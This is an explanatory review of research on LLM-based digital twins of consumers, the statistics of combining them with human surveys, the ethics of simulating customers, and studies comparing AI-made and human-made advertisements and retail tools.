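Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. One is too little variety, as the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another is stereotyping, as even twins given a person's full record answered more like a twin given only that person's demographics than like the person. A third is representation bias, as the twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

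Digital twins of real consumers also showed ideological bias and excessive rationality. They considered online targeting less intrusive than their human counterparts did, so an advertiser who tested a campaign on them could underestimate how many people would object. They also tended to have perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and they didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. Companies often use this effect when they design a range of prices.

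Tests that use famous experiments can make digital twins look more accurate than they are. The twins reproduced the published effect in a well-known experiment on default options, but showed no such effect in a new experiment on the same subject. The published results were probably in the model's training data.

A better model may not fix these problems. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232, with GPT-4.1. They then trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the same question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 questions don't contain much information about how a person will answer an unrelated one. In the twins' favour, the conventional model needed about 180 people's answers to match them, and they had been given none.

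### Do twins improve with better data?

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They built each twin from up to 766 of the participant's answers and tested it on 183 other questions from the same survey. They compared 60 combinations of model, amount of data and style of prompt, using three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Google's Gemma 4 achieved the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 the highest correlation, 0.590.

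In this study, one version of Qwen 3 was 10.8 percentage points more accurate with all the personal data than with none, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in the American study. Raw questions and answers also produced more accurate twins than a written summary of each person. One participant had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of several points on a scale, for a statement about getting annoyed. The summary reduced this to a statement that she does not get annoyed.

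The authors think the German survey contains more information that distinguishes people from one another than the American personality tests do. Its answers were probably also easier to predict. The researchers held back a random fifth of the survey's questions, so a twin usually had the person's answers to other questions on the same topics. Many questions were about work, income, housing or migration, where one fact about a person often implies another. A person's employment history is useful for predicting their income, but much less useful for predicting whether they will like a commercial. The survey had no questions about brands or product choices comparable to those in consumer research.

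In 2026, Deng and colleagues tested twins on actual marketing material. They recruited 317 American homeowners with household incomes of at least $75,000 and interviewed them about windows and doors. An AI interviewer spoke to 139 of them, 154 recorded answers to fixed questions, and professional interviewers spoke to 24. Everyone then rated two mailers and two commercials from a building-products company and ranked two sets of three marketing claims.

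With about $5,000 spent on each method, the AI interviews uncovered 238 different customer needs, compared with 188 from the fixed questions and 109 from the professional interviewers. Nearly all of the advantage over the professionals came from price, because an AI interview cost $33 and a professional one cost $163. In samples of 24 interviews, the AI and the professionals uncovered about the same number of needs. Participants sounded more positive and energetic when they spoke to a person. A language model also counted the needs, so the totals depend partly on its judgement.

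The longer AI interviews did not produce more accurate twins than the fixed questions. The researchers made twins of participants in both groups with a small Gemini 3.1 model. On the mailers and commercials, the twins were 74.3% accurate with the AI interviews and 74.2% with the fixed questions, while personas with only demographics scored about 73%. On the claims, both kinds of interview twin put about 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The interview twins also received the participants' scores on price consciousness and other traits, so the small gain over demographics may not come entirely from the interviews.

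One reason for the errors is that people react to an advertisement quickly, while the twins gave more analytical explanations. Another is that an interview about buying windows may contain nothing relevant to a particular commercial. Giving the twin the person's reaction to one similar advertisement raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7%, a bigger gain than a whole interview provided. Even when the twin could read the person's own explanation of their reaction, accuracy reached only 81.5%.

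Tests against real purchases are rarer. *TwinStore* (2026) simulated a shop using models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and gave its artificial shoppers the purchase histories of real American households. The simulated purchases matched later receipts about as well as the households' own past purchases did. This is a good result for realism, but a shop with the same receipts could do about as well by assuming that people will keep buying what they already buy. A simulation is more useful if it correctly predicts the effect of a change in the shop, such as a new price.

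### Why changing only the price can go wrong

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identified a problem with simulated price tests that better models may not solve. They asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, whether a customer would buy each of 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, showing each person a random price for every product. Survey respondents were less likely to buy at higher prices, as economic theory predicts, but in the simulation purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

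This happens because the model infers other details from the price. Suppose a shampoo that normally costs $6 appears in the prompt at $3. In the text a model learns from, low prices tend to occur in cheap shops, where competing shampoos are cheap too, or on products close to expiry. The model has only the prompt to go on, so it assumes a situation that fits the price, and the $3 shampoo no longer looks like a bargain. Gui and Toubia tested this by asking the model for the missing details. When they raised the price, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, higher prices for competing products and a longer time until expiry.

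In a human survey, randomizing the price doesn't change what the respondent paid last month. The company wants to know what happens if it sets the price to $3 and everything else stays the same, written P(purchase | do(price = $3)) in causal inference. But the prompt can also be read as asking what customers do in situations where the price happens to be $3, which is P(purchase | price = $3). These questions have different answers, but the prompt is the same for both, so no model, however good, can give both correct answers to it.

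Adding details to the prompt can make simulated customers less realistic. In a test of Coca-Cola purchases, when the prompt specified a competing product's price, the simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, predictions improved and then got worse as researchers increased the number of facts about each customer from 14 to 30, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to anything the prompt mentioned.

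They propose telling the model about the experiment. The new prompt explains that a customer is answering a survey, that the survey draws the price at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know this. In human research, participants usually aren't told about the design because knowing it could change their behaviour. The explanation helps with a simulated participant because it has no real circumstances for the experiment to hold constant.

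The new prompt reduced errors in every model tested, up to GPT-4.1, by 1% to over 60%. With GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, still far too large for setting prices. Training the model on human answers about other product categories helped much more, and combined with the new prompt it cut the error to 11 points. The new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behavior, while the old one asked it to be a customer, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role.

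The objection applies to any test that changes one feature to measure its effect, such as package size or a health claim. It matters less when a company compares finished product ideas, as Maier and colleagues did, because the company then wants to know which idea people prefer, not the effect of a single feature.

### Using twins to supplement a human survey

A company doesn't have to choose between people and twins. It can survey some people, create twins of them and of many others from the same population, and use the twins to make the human result more precise. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. To estimate the average purchase intent for a shampoo, the company calculates:

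estimate = average of the people surveyed + λ × (average of the other twins − average of the surveyed people's twins)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight given to the twins' scores. Suppose 500 people give an average of 3.9, their twins average 3.4, and a very large number of other twins average 3.5. The twins' scores are too low, but that error affects both twin averages and cancels out when they are compared. The 0.1 difference between them suggests that the 500 people happened to be slightly less keen than the population. With a weight of 0.5, the company raises its estimate from 3.9 to 3.95.

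How much this helps depends on the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, written ρ (rho). If the number of other twins is unlimited, their average has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is:

(σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n

In this formula, n is the number of people surveyed, σ is the standard deviation of their answers and s is the standard deviation of the twins' answers. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσ/s. That weight gives a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²) / n, compared with σ² / n for a survey without twins. The variance therefore falls by a fraction ρ², and the company can cut its human sample by the same fraction without losing precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for planning studies.

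| Correlation between people and twins | Respondents saved | Needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 990 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.32 | 10% | 900 |
| 0.59 | 35% | 650 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |

At the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, even an unlimited number of twins would let a company survey only 40 fewer people out of 1,000. With the best German result, it could survey about 350 fewer, if that result held for marketing questions. The saving is smaller with a limited number of twins, and it halves if there are only as many other twins as people surveyed. Each person in Twin-2K-500 spent over two hours answering questions, so a company would have to reuse the twins in many surveys before the savings outweighed the effort of creating them.

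Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether current twins can reduce the number of human respondents a study needs. They define statistical substitutability as the extent to which twins can replace human answers without making a result less precise or less valid. They analysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using twins that ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Ten of the 12 correlations between twin and human answers were below 0.1. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the number of respondents needed by at most 6.7%.

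The twins could reproduce an experiment's average result without reducing the number of people it needed. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. But the correlation between people's responses and their twins' was only 0.003, so the twins gave no information about who would respond more or less strongly than average. Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of the people they needed. In 500 attempts for each experiment at its full size, the twins never made up for the missing 10%.

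Newer models did slightly better on questions about how American Democrats and Republicans see each other. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22, and the largest possible saving for any model was 6.9%. Longer descriptions of the respondents helped some models and made others worse.

Simulated answers may reduce the need for survey data more in other kinds of research. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work on conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products with different combinations of features and prices. Combining generated choices with real ones reduced the survey data needed by 25% to 80% in two studies. The method estimated how the simulated choices differed from the real ones instead of treating them as equivalent.

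*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that treating a model's predictions as real observations biases the results, and that poor predictions can make an estimate worse even when researchers use them correctly. A company has to use its human sample to estimate how much weight to give the predictions, and if that sample is small, it may choose a bad weight.

### Ethical problems

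The participants in the American twin studies volunteered for research, but a shopper with a loyalty card may not know that the shop could use their data to create a twin. Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that companies can make twins from the customer records, loyalty programmes and repeat surveys they already have. They present this as an advantage because it avoids the cost of new interviews, but those interviews are also when a company would naturally ask for consent.

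A company can ask a customer's twin anything, including questions about health, politics or debt that the customer would have refused to answer. The low correlations do little to protect people, because a company may act on a wrong answer as readily as on a right one. Companies can reply that they have predicted customers' behaviour for decades and that a twin is only another prediction, but that defence is reasonable mainly for predictions such as how much shampoo someone will buy. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives in public debate, notes that people have no way to see, sanction or correct the systems that simulate them. A company could address much of this objection by asking for separate consent to simulation, limiting the topics and deleting the twin on request.

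Simulation can also make minority groups seem more uniform than they are. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) cites research in which ChatGPT consistently portrayed racial minorities as more alike than White Americans. Much of what models learn about marginalised groups comes from other people's descriptions of them, according to the same paper. Demographic personas are especially prone to this problem because knowing someone's demographics tells you little about them. According to *RealCompanion*, demographics explain only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people respond.

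A shampoo company might end up making a product for curly hair that suits a stereotype of its buyers. Those buyers also lose a chance to influence what companies make for them. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, warns that replacing participants with simulations can take away marginalised groups' opportunities to shape decisions that affect them. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) summarises an objection by Agnew and colleagues that such replacement conflicts with the values of representation and inclusion, however accurate the model is.

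Human panels also have gaps, and some groups are expensive to recruit. But a company can't assume that a model will fill those gaps, because the twins were less accurate for people with less education and income. Maier and colleagues, whose results were otherwise favourable, also advise caution about subgroups. Their simulated consumers reproduced differences by age and income fairly well but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity. It would be safer to use simulation for the first selection of ideas and spend some of the money saved on interviewing people from the groups that models represent badly.

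A research supplier could also sell synthetic answers as human ones. None of these studies documents a case, but suppliers have an incentive to do it because simulated answers cost far less and are hard to tell from real ones in a table of results. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Reporting the same margin for 1,000 synthetic respondents would be meaningless, because adding more simulated people doesn't reduce the model's own errors.

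Even an honest supplier can mislead a client by describing a panel as "1,000 consumers" and mentioning the simulation only in an appendix. To judge the results, a client needs to know how many real people took part, which model produced the other answers, when it produced them, and how well it predicted human answers to similar questions.

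## Do AI-made advertisements work as well as human-made ones?

In a large comparison of real advertisements from 2023, AI-made images got about as many clicks as human-made ones. AI images that people thought were human-made did better than average, and so did images that researchers chose using click data. Video commercials made entirely by AI scored lower than professional commercials on measures meant to predict sales. Nearly all of this evidence is based on clicks or survey answers rather than purchases.

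### Comparing "sibling" advertisements

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed advertisements that Taboola had placed on sites such as MSN and USA Today. Taboola opened its free generative tool, GenAI Ad Maker, to all its English-language advertisers on 12 July 2023. An advertiser types a description, and the tool offers several pictures. The tool made the pictures with Stable Diffusion 2, an image model from 2022, and wrote captions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

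The data cover all 305,121 English advertisements on the platform from 3 June to 15 August 2023. These appeared 16.4 billion times and received 116 million clicks. Only about 6% of advertisers tried the tool, and it supplied about 3% of the images after its launch.

Because advertisers chose when to use AI, *AI in disguise* by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues compares "sibling" advertisements, which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, some with an AI image and some with a human-made one. Siblings promote the same product and lead to the same web page. Many advertisers make such sets anyway, to find out which picture works best. Two siblings in a slide presentation of the paper both have the caption "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" and differ only in the picture.

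Advertisers also tend to keep successful advertisements running for longer. To stop this from distorting the comparison, the researchers ignored data from a set once any of its advertisements had stopped running. This left 4,633 advertisements in 1,186 sets, from 351 campaigns by 202 advertisers. The researchers treated each set as a quasi-experiment. On average, a set had about four advertisements, roughly one of them with an AI image.

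### Why the raw gap disappears

Overall, the AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, which was 17% higher than the 0.65% rate for human-made images. That lead disappeared when the researchers compared sibling images only with each other.

For example, suppose campaign A gets a click-through rate of 1.0% and campaign B gets 0.5%, with both AI and human-made images. If 52% of the AI images' impressions come from campaign A, their overall rate is 0.52 × 1.0% + 0.48 × 0.5%, or 0.76%. If only 30% of the human-made images' impressions come from campaign A, their rate is 0.30 × 1.0% + 0.70 × 0.5%, or 0.65%. The AI images appear to do better only because a larger share of their impressions came from the campaign with the higher click-through rate.

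Real campaigns differ by at least this much. In four pairs of sibling ads that Netzer and colleagues show in their slides, click-through rates ranged from about 0.5% to almost 2% across campaigns. The rates of the two ads in a pair never differed by more than 0.33 percentage points.

The researchers' model gives each quasi-experiment its own baseline, so it compares only sibling ads with each other. It uses the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without a click. Fewer than one impression in a hundred leads to a click, so a 10% change in the odds is almost the same as a 10% change in the click-through rate.

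The odds were about 4% lower for AI images after adjusting for the wording, the look of the picture and the cost of the advertising space, and about 7% lower without adjustment. Either difference could be due to chance. The margin of error on the adjusted figure runs from about 13% lower to 6% higher. The data therefore make a 17% advantage for AI very unlikely, though they can't show that the two kinds of image are exactly equal.

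Comparing sibling advertisements is still weaker than a randomised test, because Taboola's software decided who saw each one and may have shown the two kinds of picture to different people. But the results were similar in the first few days of a campaign, when the software had little information for targeting. Some advertisers may also have uploaded AI images from other tools, which the data would count as human-made. Taboola's staff and advertisers said this was rare.

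### Errors in press accounts

A later version of *AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), dated 30 December 2025, has the same main result. The slides, from February 2026, use the same 4,633 advertisements and again show AI images performing about as well as human-made ones.

Several accounts nevertheless presented the raw gap as the finding. EMARKETER's *AI ads that feel human drive stronger engagement* gives the rates of 0.76% and 0.65% without mentioning the comparison between sibling advertisements. Briefly's *Businesses Can Save Money on Ads by Using AI*, an excerpt from another outlet's article, attributes the same rates to "4,633 pairs" of siblings. The study had 4,633 advertisements, not pairs, and the gap disappears when siblings are compared.

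Taboola's press release, *AI Ads Match Human Creative in Major Report* (2026), gives the raw rates but adds that AI-made and human-made advertisements performed comparably under the tightest controls. A Taboola marketing page also says this, but it presents the raw rates as averages across more than 300,000 advertisements, whereas in the January 2025 paper they come from about 370 million impressions, roughly 2% of the total. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, correctly reported that sibling advertisements performed equally but dated the data to 2025, which could lead readers to think that the study tested much newer image models.

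### Images that don't look like AI

The average does not show the large difference between AI images. Exner and colleagues measured each picture's perceived artificiality, or how strongly viewers think AI made it, whether or not it did. Five people recruited online rated each of the 1,751 different pictures on a five-point scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated", and the researchers converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 1.

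The AI images had an average rating of 0.49 and the human-made ones 0.38, so people could tell them apart only slightly. People rated 47% of the AI images as likely or definitely human-made, and 25% of the human-made images as likely or definitely AI. Taboola didn't tell the people who saw the advertisements which ones used AI.

| Raw click-through rate | Looks human-made, or raters unsure | Looks AI-made |
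|---|---|---|
| **AI image** | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| **Human-made image** | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These raw rates mix different campaigns, so the researchers also added perceived artificiality to their model of siblings. In the January 2025 version, the effect of using an AI image is:

difference in log-odds = 0.287 − 0.518 × perceived artificiality

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a difference in log-odds gives the ratio of the odds. For a picture that looks definitely human-made, artificiality is 0 and the difference in log-odds is 0.287. Since e^0.287 is 1.33, the odds of a click are 33% higher.

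| Perceived artificiality | Difference in log-odds | Odds of a click with an AI image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (definitely human-made) | +0.29 | 33% higher |
| 0.25 (likely human-made) | +0.16 | 17% higher |
| 0.5 (not sure) | +0.03 | 3% higher |
| 0.75 (likely AI) | −0.10 | 10% lower |
| 1 (definitely AI) | −0.23 | 21% lower |

AI-made and human-made images perform equally well at a score of about 0.55 (0.287 / 0.518). The average AI image scored 0.49, close to that point, which is why AI had no clear advantage or disadvantage overall.

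Each row compares an AI image with a human-made image that looks equally artificial, but an advertiser's alternative is more often a human-made image that looks human-made. Human-made images also seemed to get fewer clicks the more artificial they looked, although that could be chance. If this estimate is included, the odds of a click are about a third lower for an AI image that looks completely artificial than for a human-made image that looks completely human-made.

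The 33% and 21% figures are the least certain. Only 6% of the AI images fell into the "definitely human-made" category and 8% into "definitely AI-generated", so both figures depend heavily on the assumption that the effect is linear.

It's also unclear whether viewers avoided these pictures because they suspected AI, since a flaw such as a mangled hand makes a picture worse as well as making it look AI-made. The researchers adjusted for visual features such as sharpness, colour and attractiveness, but these don't cover everything that can be wrong with a picture. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), a study of advertisements written by a language model, found that preference for the AI advertisement was 21.2% lower when participants correctly identified it as AI-made, though 50.3% still preferred it to the human one. Participants in that study were looking for signs of AI, whereas people scrolling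 past a news article usually aren't.

### What makes an image look artificial

In the January 2025 analysis, strong colours, warm tones and visible text made pictures look more AI-made, while medium-sized and large faces made them look more human-made. The tool's images were in fact more colourful than human-made ones, but they contained text less often. The tool also tended to produce large faces, which may have helped its pictures pass as human-made.

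The January 2025 version of the paper reported that more attractive pictures looked more human-made, but the later version, a conference abstract titled *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), describes attractiveness as a sign of AI. This change makes Taboola's advice to avoid overly polished pictures less reliable than its advice about strong colours and large faces, which both versions support.

A company could have a few people rate how much its pictures look AI-made before it uses them. The Marketing Science Institute's *Sibling Rivalry* recommends such a "looks-like-AI" score. This would probably catch the worst pictures, but these studies don't show that replacing them raises clicks.

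Exner and colleagues also recreated a sample of 48 images with two newer models from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. The new pictures looked less artificial on average, but their scores still ranged from 0.28 to about 0.75. Image models have improved since then, so a smaller share of pictures probably looks artificial today. The penalty for looking artificial could be smaller or larger than in 2023, because the public has now seen far more AI images.

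### Purchases and types of advertiser

The researchers also compared conversion rates for Taboola campaigns aimed at purchases. They found no significant difference between AI-made and human-made images, whether or not the AI-made images looked artificial.

The estimate is too imprecise to show that advertisers don't have to trade quality for quantity, though Taboola presents it as proof. If the researchers used the same kind of model as for clicks, the margin of error runs from about 5% lower odds of a purchase to 46% higher. The researchers also had no data on the content of the pages people reached, which strongly affects whether they buy.

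Smaller and less experienced advertisers benefited more from AI images than larger ones. This fits the hope that generative AI will help firms that can't afford a designer. "Arbitrage" advertisers, which pay for visitors and earn money by showing them other advertisements, got significantly fewer clicks when they used AI images. Exner and colleagues suggest that these companies had already refined their human-made images through constant testing and had not yet learned to do the same with AI ones.

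### Choosing images with the help of click data

Taboola's advertisers picked AI images by eye. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, the marketing scholars Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura instead built a system that predicts which images will attract clicks. They tested it on Instagram with an outdoor activities company that needed landscape backgrounds for its advertisements.

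According to the *Online Appendix* (Daviet and Nishimura, 2026), the system's image generator describes every landscape with 304 numbers. Of these, 48 describe the layout, such as where the water and mountains are, and 256 describe the style. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the picture, so software can search for better pictures by adjusting the numbers.

Two further models use the same 304 numbers. AcceptAI predicts whether the company's managers would accept a picture as suitable for the brand, and PerfAI predicts the picture's click-through rate. The researchers trained both in nine rounds of active learning. In each round, the system chose the pictures whose results would help most in finding the best ones, and the researchers updated the models with those results.

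The predictions are useful because results for a single picture are unreliable. The researchers assumed 4,000 impressions per picture, which gives about 26 clicks at a click-through rate of 0.65%, and chance alone could easily change that number by five or more. PerfAI can learn from all the pictures together, so a lake scene that gets extra clicks by chance has less influence if similar lake scenes did badly.

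The system needed both models because few of the pictures in the top quarter for predicted click-through rate were also in the top quarter for fit with the brand. If the company had chosen pictures by predicted clicks alone, it would have ended up with many that its managers didn't want.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the results.

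| Source of the images | Average click-through rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI guided by predicted clicks and brand fit | 0.98% | 0.26 points |
| AI optimised only for attractiveness | 0.78% | 0.41 points |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31 points |

The guided system's average was 51% higher than the designer's, and its batch beat the designer's in 99.59% of the samples in the statistical analysis. Its results also varied least, so the company was less likely to pay for a picture that hardly anyone clicked on.

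However, the AI system had learned from nine rounds of click data. A designer who studied the same data might also have improved, so the test doesn't show that AI is better at designing pictures under equal conditions. The AI optimized only for attractiveness had a much smaller lead over the designer, which suggests that the click data and brand checks produced a good part of the gain. The test also involved only one designer, one company and pictures of landscapes, which don't include the hands, faces or product labels that a model can get wrong.

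The researchers repeated the test 18 months later, during a busy booking season, without retraining the system. Its images had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. INFORMS says this confirms that what the system had learned was durable, but its lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%. The company may have had better human designs by then, or what the system had learned may have become outdated. People who are ready to book a trip may also click regardless of the background.

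Click data can improve text as well. Meta trained a model called AdLlama to write variations of advertisers' text, rewarding it for versions that were predicted to perform better based on past Facebook advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a ten-week randomised test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, AdLlama achieved a 6.7% higher click-through rate than a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. This is strong evidence for training on performance data, but the test compared two AI models and doesn't show how either would do against a copywriter.

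In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), researchers had one model propose variants of human-written advertisements and a second model rank them. The first model then used the ranking to refine the variants. When the researchers tested 50 versions on real audiences, the six best were all AI-refined, and the top one had 45.1% higher engagement than the best human-written advertisement.

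That figure compares the best versions rather than the average ones. If a company tests more AI versions than human ones, an AI version is more likely to come first even if both kinds are equally good. The top result in any large test also tends to be partly due to luck. But the best version matters more to the company than the average, as with product ideas.

### AI commercials compared with professional ones

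The most prominent result against AI comes from a test of video commercials. The market research company Ipsos and two Syracuse University researchers showed 20 commercials to 3,000 Americans. Half were existing commercials made by professional teams for ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, and half were AI versions for the same brands.

To make the AI versions for Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem*, the researchers gave each original 30-second commercial to Google's Gemini. Gemini worked out a creative brief that could have led to it, which is a short document setting out an advertisement's aim, audience, message and tone. It then used the brief to develop a new concept and a list of shots, which OpenAI's video model Sora 2 turned into a commercial. Nobody edited the result, but the researchers sometimes generated several versions until one had no obvious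 faults. Rejected versions included strange movements, disfigured people and awkward eating.

Respondents watched the commercials among other distracting material, as they might at home. Ipsos then calculated two scores. The short-term score multiplies how well people remember the advertisement and its brand by how much the ad changes their likelihood of choosing the brand. The long-term score multiplies the same measure of memory by the change in how people feel about the brand. An entertaining commercial therefore scores badly if viewers can't remember what it was for.

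The human-made commercials scored 14% higher on the short-term measure and 17% higher on the long-term one. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that human-made commercials were 11 points above Ipsos's benchmark and AI ones 5 points below it. If the benchmark is 100, the human-made score of 111 is 17% above the AI score of 95, and the AI score is 14% below the human-made one, so the press release and the report may express the same short-term gap differently.

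The gap in viewers' opinions of the commercials was smaller than the gap in these scores. Of the viewers, 55% found the human-made commercials entertaining and 56% found them eye-catching, compared with 48% and 52% for the AI versions. AI did best with simple demonstrations of a problem and a product that solves it, as in its commercials for Febreze and Herbal Essences. It did worse when the brief called for humour or a story. The brief for Fiat asked for a "playful, rebellious edge", but the AI version was among the least emotionally stirring of the 20. Both Cheerios commercials scored near the top of Ipsos's database, which the researchers attribute to an unusually good brief about keeping your heart healthy for the people who need you.

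The test probably favoured the human-made commercials. Gemini reconstructed each brief from a finished commercial, so the AI received only a summary of someone else's idea, without the customer research or client discussions that the original team probably had. A real agency would also edit the AI's footage, choose the music and replace weak scenes. The test shows how well AI does without creative help from people, but few major brands would make a commercial that way.

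Some viewers may also have seen the human-made commercials before, which could have made the brand easier to remember. According to Syracuse University, these commercials all dated from before 2021, to ensure that none had been made with AI. That can't be true of all of them, because one of the brands is Ray-Ban Meta, and Meta only took that name in October 2021. The Ipsos report more cautiously describes them as involving "limited-to-no use" of generative AI.

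The scores predict an advertisement's effect on sales but don't measure it. Ipsos reports that its highest-scoring advertisements produce 44% more additional sales on average, based on more than 1,000 comparisons with statistical estimates of advertising's contribution to sales. This supports the use of the score, but it doesn't mean that a 14% higher score leads to 14% more sales. Ipsos also sells advertisement testing, and the report recommends that companies invest in tools to check how effective their AI-made advertisements are.

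Finally, the study compared only ten pairs of commercials, and having 3,000 respondents doesn't make up for that. The human-made commercial for the pet retailer Chewy was the most effective, and one exceptional commercial can noticeably raise an average of ten. The headline of a Harvard Business Review article by one of the researchers, *AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026), is therefore broader than the evidence supports.

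### Could viewers tell which commercials were AI-made?

According to the Ipsos report on the test, 25% of people who saw an AI commercial were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. In the Syracuse press release on the same test, the figure is 13%, though the wording is almost the same. In both, 40% of all viewers were unsure whether AI had made the commercial they saw.

The two figures can't both be correct for the same question and the same group of people, and neither organisation has explained the difference. The safest reading is that between an eighth and a quarter of viewers suspected AI.

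Ipsos says that 25% "correctly detected" AI, but even if that figure is right, it would overstate people's ability to recognize AI, because some viewers would suspect any commercial. The Syracuse release reports that 13% also suspected the human-made commercials. If so, viewers were no more likely to suspect AI when a commercial was made with it. Obvious signs of AI are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in effectiveness, unlike in the Taboola study, where images that looked artificial got fewer clicks.

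### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. In the Taboola study, more than 99 out of 100 impressions led to no click, and the data don't show whether those viewers remembered or liked the brand. Ipsos measured the effect on everyone who watched. Clicks and brand building don't always go together, since people can click on a picture of a cheap gazebo without remembering the seller, and a touching commercial can build a brand for years without getting any clicks.

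The human-made ads used for comparison were also very different. Taboola's advertisers mostly wanted sales leads or purchases, and many of their human-made pictures probably took little time or money. Ipsos compared AI with commercials that major brands had paid professionals to make. An AI system could make better ads than the first group and worse ads than the second.

Video is also harder to make than a still image, because a 30-second commercial needs people who look the same from shot to shot, natural movement and usually a story. Only 30% of the AI commercials told a story, compared with 49% of advertisements in other Ipsos research. Still, in an experiment described by MIT IDE, personalised AI videos had a click-through rate 6.5% higher than generic videos.

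Selection may matter even more. Suppose that AI and human-made pictures are equally good, with click-through rates that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.65% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If a company generates ten AI pictures and can reliably identify the best one, that picture will have an expected rate of about 0.96%, almost 50% above the average. The actual gain would be smaller because real tests contain noise.

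The studies fit this pattern fairly well. Daviet and Nishimura used click data to select their images and found a large advantage for AI. Taboola's advertisers chose from a few options by eye and got about the same results as with human-made pictures. The Ipsos researchers rejected commercials with visible faults but didn't look for the most effective ones, and the AI commercials did worse. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because the studies differed in many other ways. Researchers at New York University and Emory University found in another experiment that advertisements created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*.

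The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. Pictures made with Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022, matched human-made ones, while commercials made with Sora 2, released in 2025, scored lower than human-made ones. Newer models should still narrow the gap in video by producing fewer visible faults. But most viewers of the Ipsos commercials didn't suspect AI, so more realistic footage may help less than a better idea for the commercial.

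## What happens to sales and to shoppers when a store adopts it?

The advertising studies mostly measured clicks, but an online store can also track purchases, returns and ratings. In seven field experiments at one large online retailer, generative AI raised sales by 2% to 3% in search and product descriptions, and by 16% where a chatbot answered questions that nobody had been answering. Returns and ratings did not measurably worsen. This suggests that buyers were about as satisfied as before, but it does not show whether shoppers were better off.

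Stores already run such tools on a large scale. About half of Walmart app users have tried the company's assistant, Sparky, and over 300 million customers used Amazon's assistant, Rufus, in a single year, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart, Amazon say AI boosts ecommerce sales*. Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" in the United States in May 2026, according to the software firm Amalytix. As of 2025, more than 10 million sellers had used eBay's generative tools for over 300 million listings, according to eBay figures reported in Value Added Resource's *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business*.

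Amazon has also claimed that Rufus was on pace to bring in an extra $10 billion in sales (Smith, 2025, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*). This is a company figure, not a published experiment, and it could be too high if it counts people who were about to buy anyway.

### Seven experiments at one retailer

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed seven randomised experiments that a cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer connects hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers with shoppers in more than 100 countries, and also sells its own products. It randomly assigned shoppers in six experiments and products in the seventh, on advertising titles. Prices were the same in the treatment and control groups.

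The table shows percentage changes relative to the control group.

| Use of AI | What the control group received | Sales | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Translating and clarifying search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | The existing human-written text, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% |
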